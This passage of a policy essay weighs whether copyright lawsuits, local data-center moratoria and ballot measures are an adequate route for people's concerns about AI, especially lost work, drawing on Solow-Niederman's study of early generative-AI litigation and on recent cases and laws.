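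The last distortion is relocation, in which the harm moves elsewhere. When residents get a cell tower moved, other households end up living near it. A town that bans data centers may send them to the next county. Nearly 600 local moratoria and restrictions are in place, but the United States has almost 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so fewer than 2 per cent have one. The evidence for relocation is thinner than for the other distortions because counts of moratoria don't show where developers went next.

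### The case for routing

For people who lose work to AI, a copyright settlement is a poor remedy compared with a law that would replace their lost income. But most of them have no such law, and taking their concerns to an available venue looks much better than having no remedy at all.

In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, the legal scholar Solow-Niederman (2024) looks at 14 early lawsuits over generative AI, mostly about copyright, and argues that courts are already regulating AI and can sometimes do it well. A lawsuit can turn a vague social problem into a concrete dispute, force a company to disclose information, and draw legislators' attention even if the plaintiff loses. When a legislature is deadlocked, a lawsuit may be the only practical option.

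Solow-Niederman suggests that a court may do better to set aside hypotheticals about artists' future incomes and ask something more concrete, such as whether the copied parts of a book are expressive. A judge probably would decide that narrower question more soundly. But the illustrator went to court because of her income, and a sound decision about expression might not help her earn a living.

Solow-Niederman also has doubts about litigation. She worries that established authors and artists bring most of the cases, and that a judge may base a general rule on unusual facts. In Getty's American lawsuit against Stability AI, for instance, one generated picture showed footballers with merged arms and a blurry Getty watermark. A judge might react to how bad the picture looks, which is a poor guide to most copyright disputes.

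The evidence is mixed on whether lawsuits reveal useful information. The case against Anthropic established that the company had kept a library of pirated books, which outsiders could hardly have proved on their own. But Solow-Niederman recounts that when OpenAI tried to move Mark Walters's libel case to federal court, the judge ordered it to name the members of its corporate entities, and the company abandoned the attempt without disclosing anything.

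Lawsuits have produced even less information about lost work. In the Kadrey case, Meta supplied the useful evidence about book sales, and it supported Meta's side. The Teamsters' suit over driverless trucks may produce more, because the union is asking for an official study that would cover job losses.

Routing concerns through available venues has a stronger record of setting agendas. The copyright cases made market dilution a widely argued question, as the briefs in the OpenAI litigation showed. In the November 2026 midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" in a speech asking Congress to act on advanced AI, according to Giella. The votes helped him raise job losses and the future of humanity in the Senate, though voters who only wanted a quiet neighbourhood may not agree with his interpretation.

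The new workplace laws are harder to attribute to the copyright lawsuits. Labor unions sponsored California's bills, which protect employees, not the novelists and freelance artists who have been suing. If the lawsuits helped at all, it was probably by making legislators more familiar with AI's effects on work.

Defenders of routing also say that existing law can be applied before legislatures act. That was true in Italy, where the privacy regulator acted ten days after the ChatGPT leak. Hung and colleagues found that several federal AI measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. Courts have been much slower than the regulator. The Authors Guild has waited more than three years for a ruling on fair use in its case against OpenAI, while California introduced and passed SB 951 within a single two-year session.

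Many partial remedies may also add up. Five remedies that each removed a tenth of the remaining harm would together remove 41 per cent of the original harm, but only if they addressed different parts of the problem. The families suing over chatbots and suicide have come closest to this, since companies introduced parental controls and age limits while legislators considered broader rules. The illustrator's possible remedies overlap much more, because a settlement, a licence fee and a ban on memorising pictures all concern copying. She could win all three and still recover almost none of her lost commissions.

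The payments are also small compared with the help the industry gets from governments. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, fifty times the Anthropic settlement.

Partial remedies might also reduce the pressure for better ones. There is little sign of that so far with AI, since California passed workplace laws and members of Congress proposed others while the copyright cases and data center disputes were at their height. But it may have happened with recorded music. Once composers had their royalty, they had less reason to keep fighting alongside the musicians whose jobs were at risk, and those musicians waited more than thirty years for a remedy.
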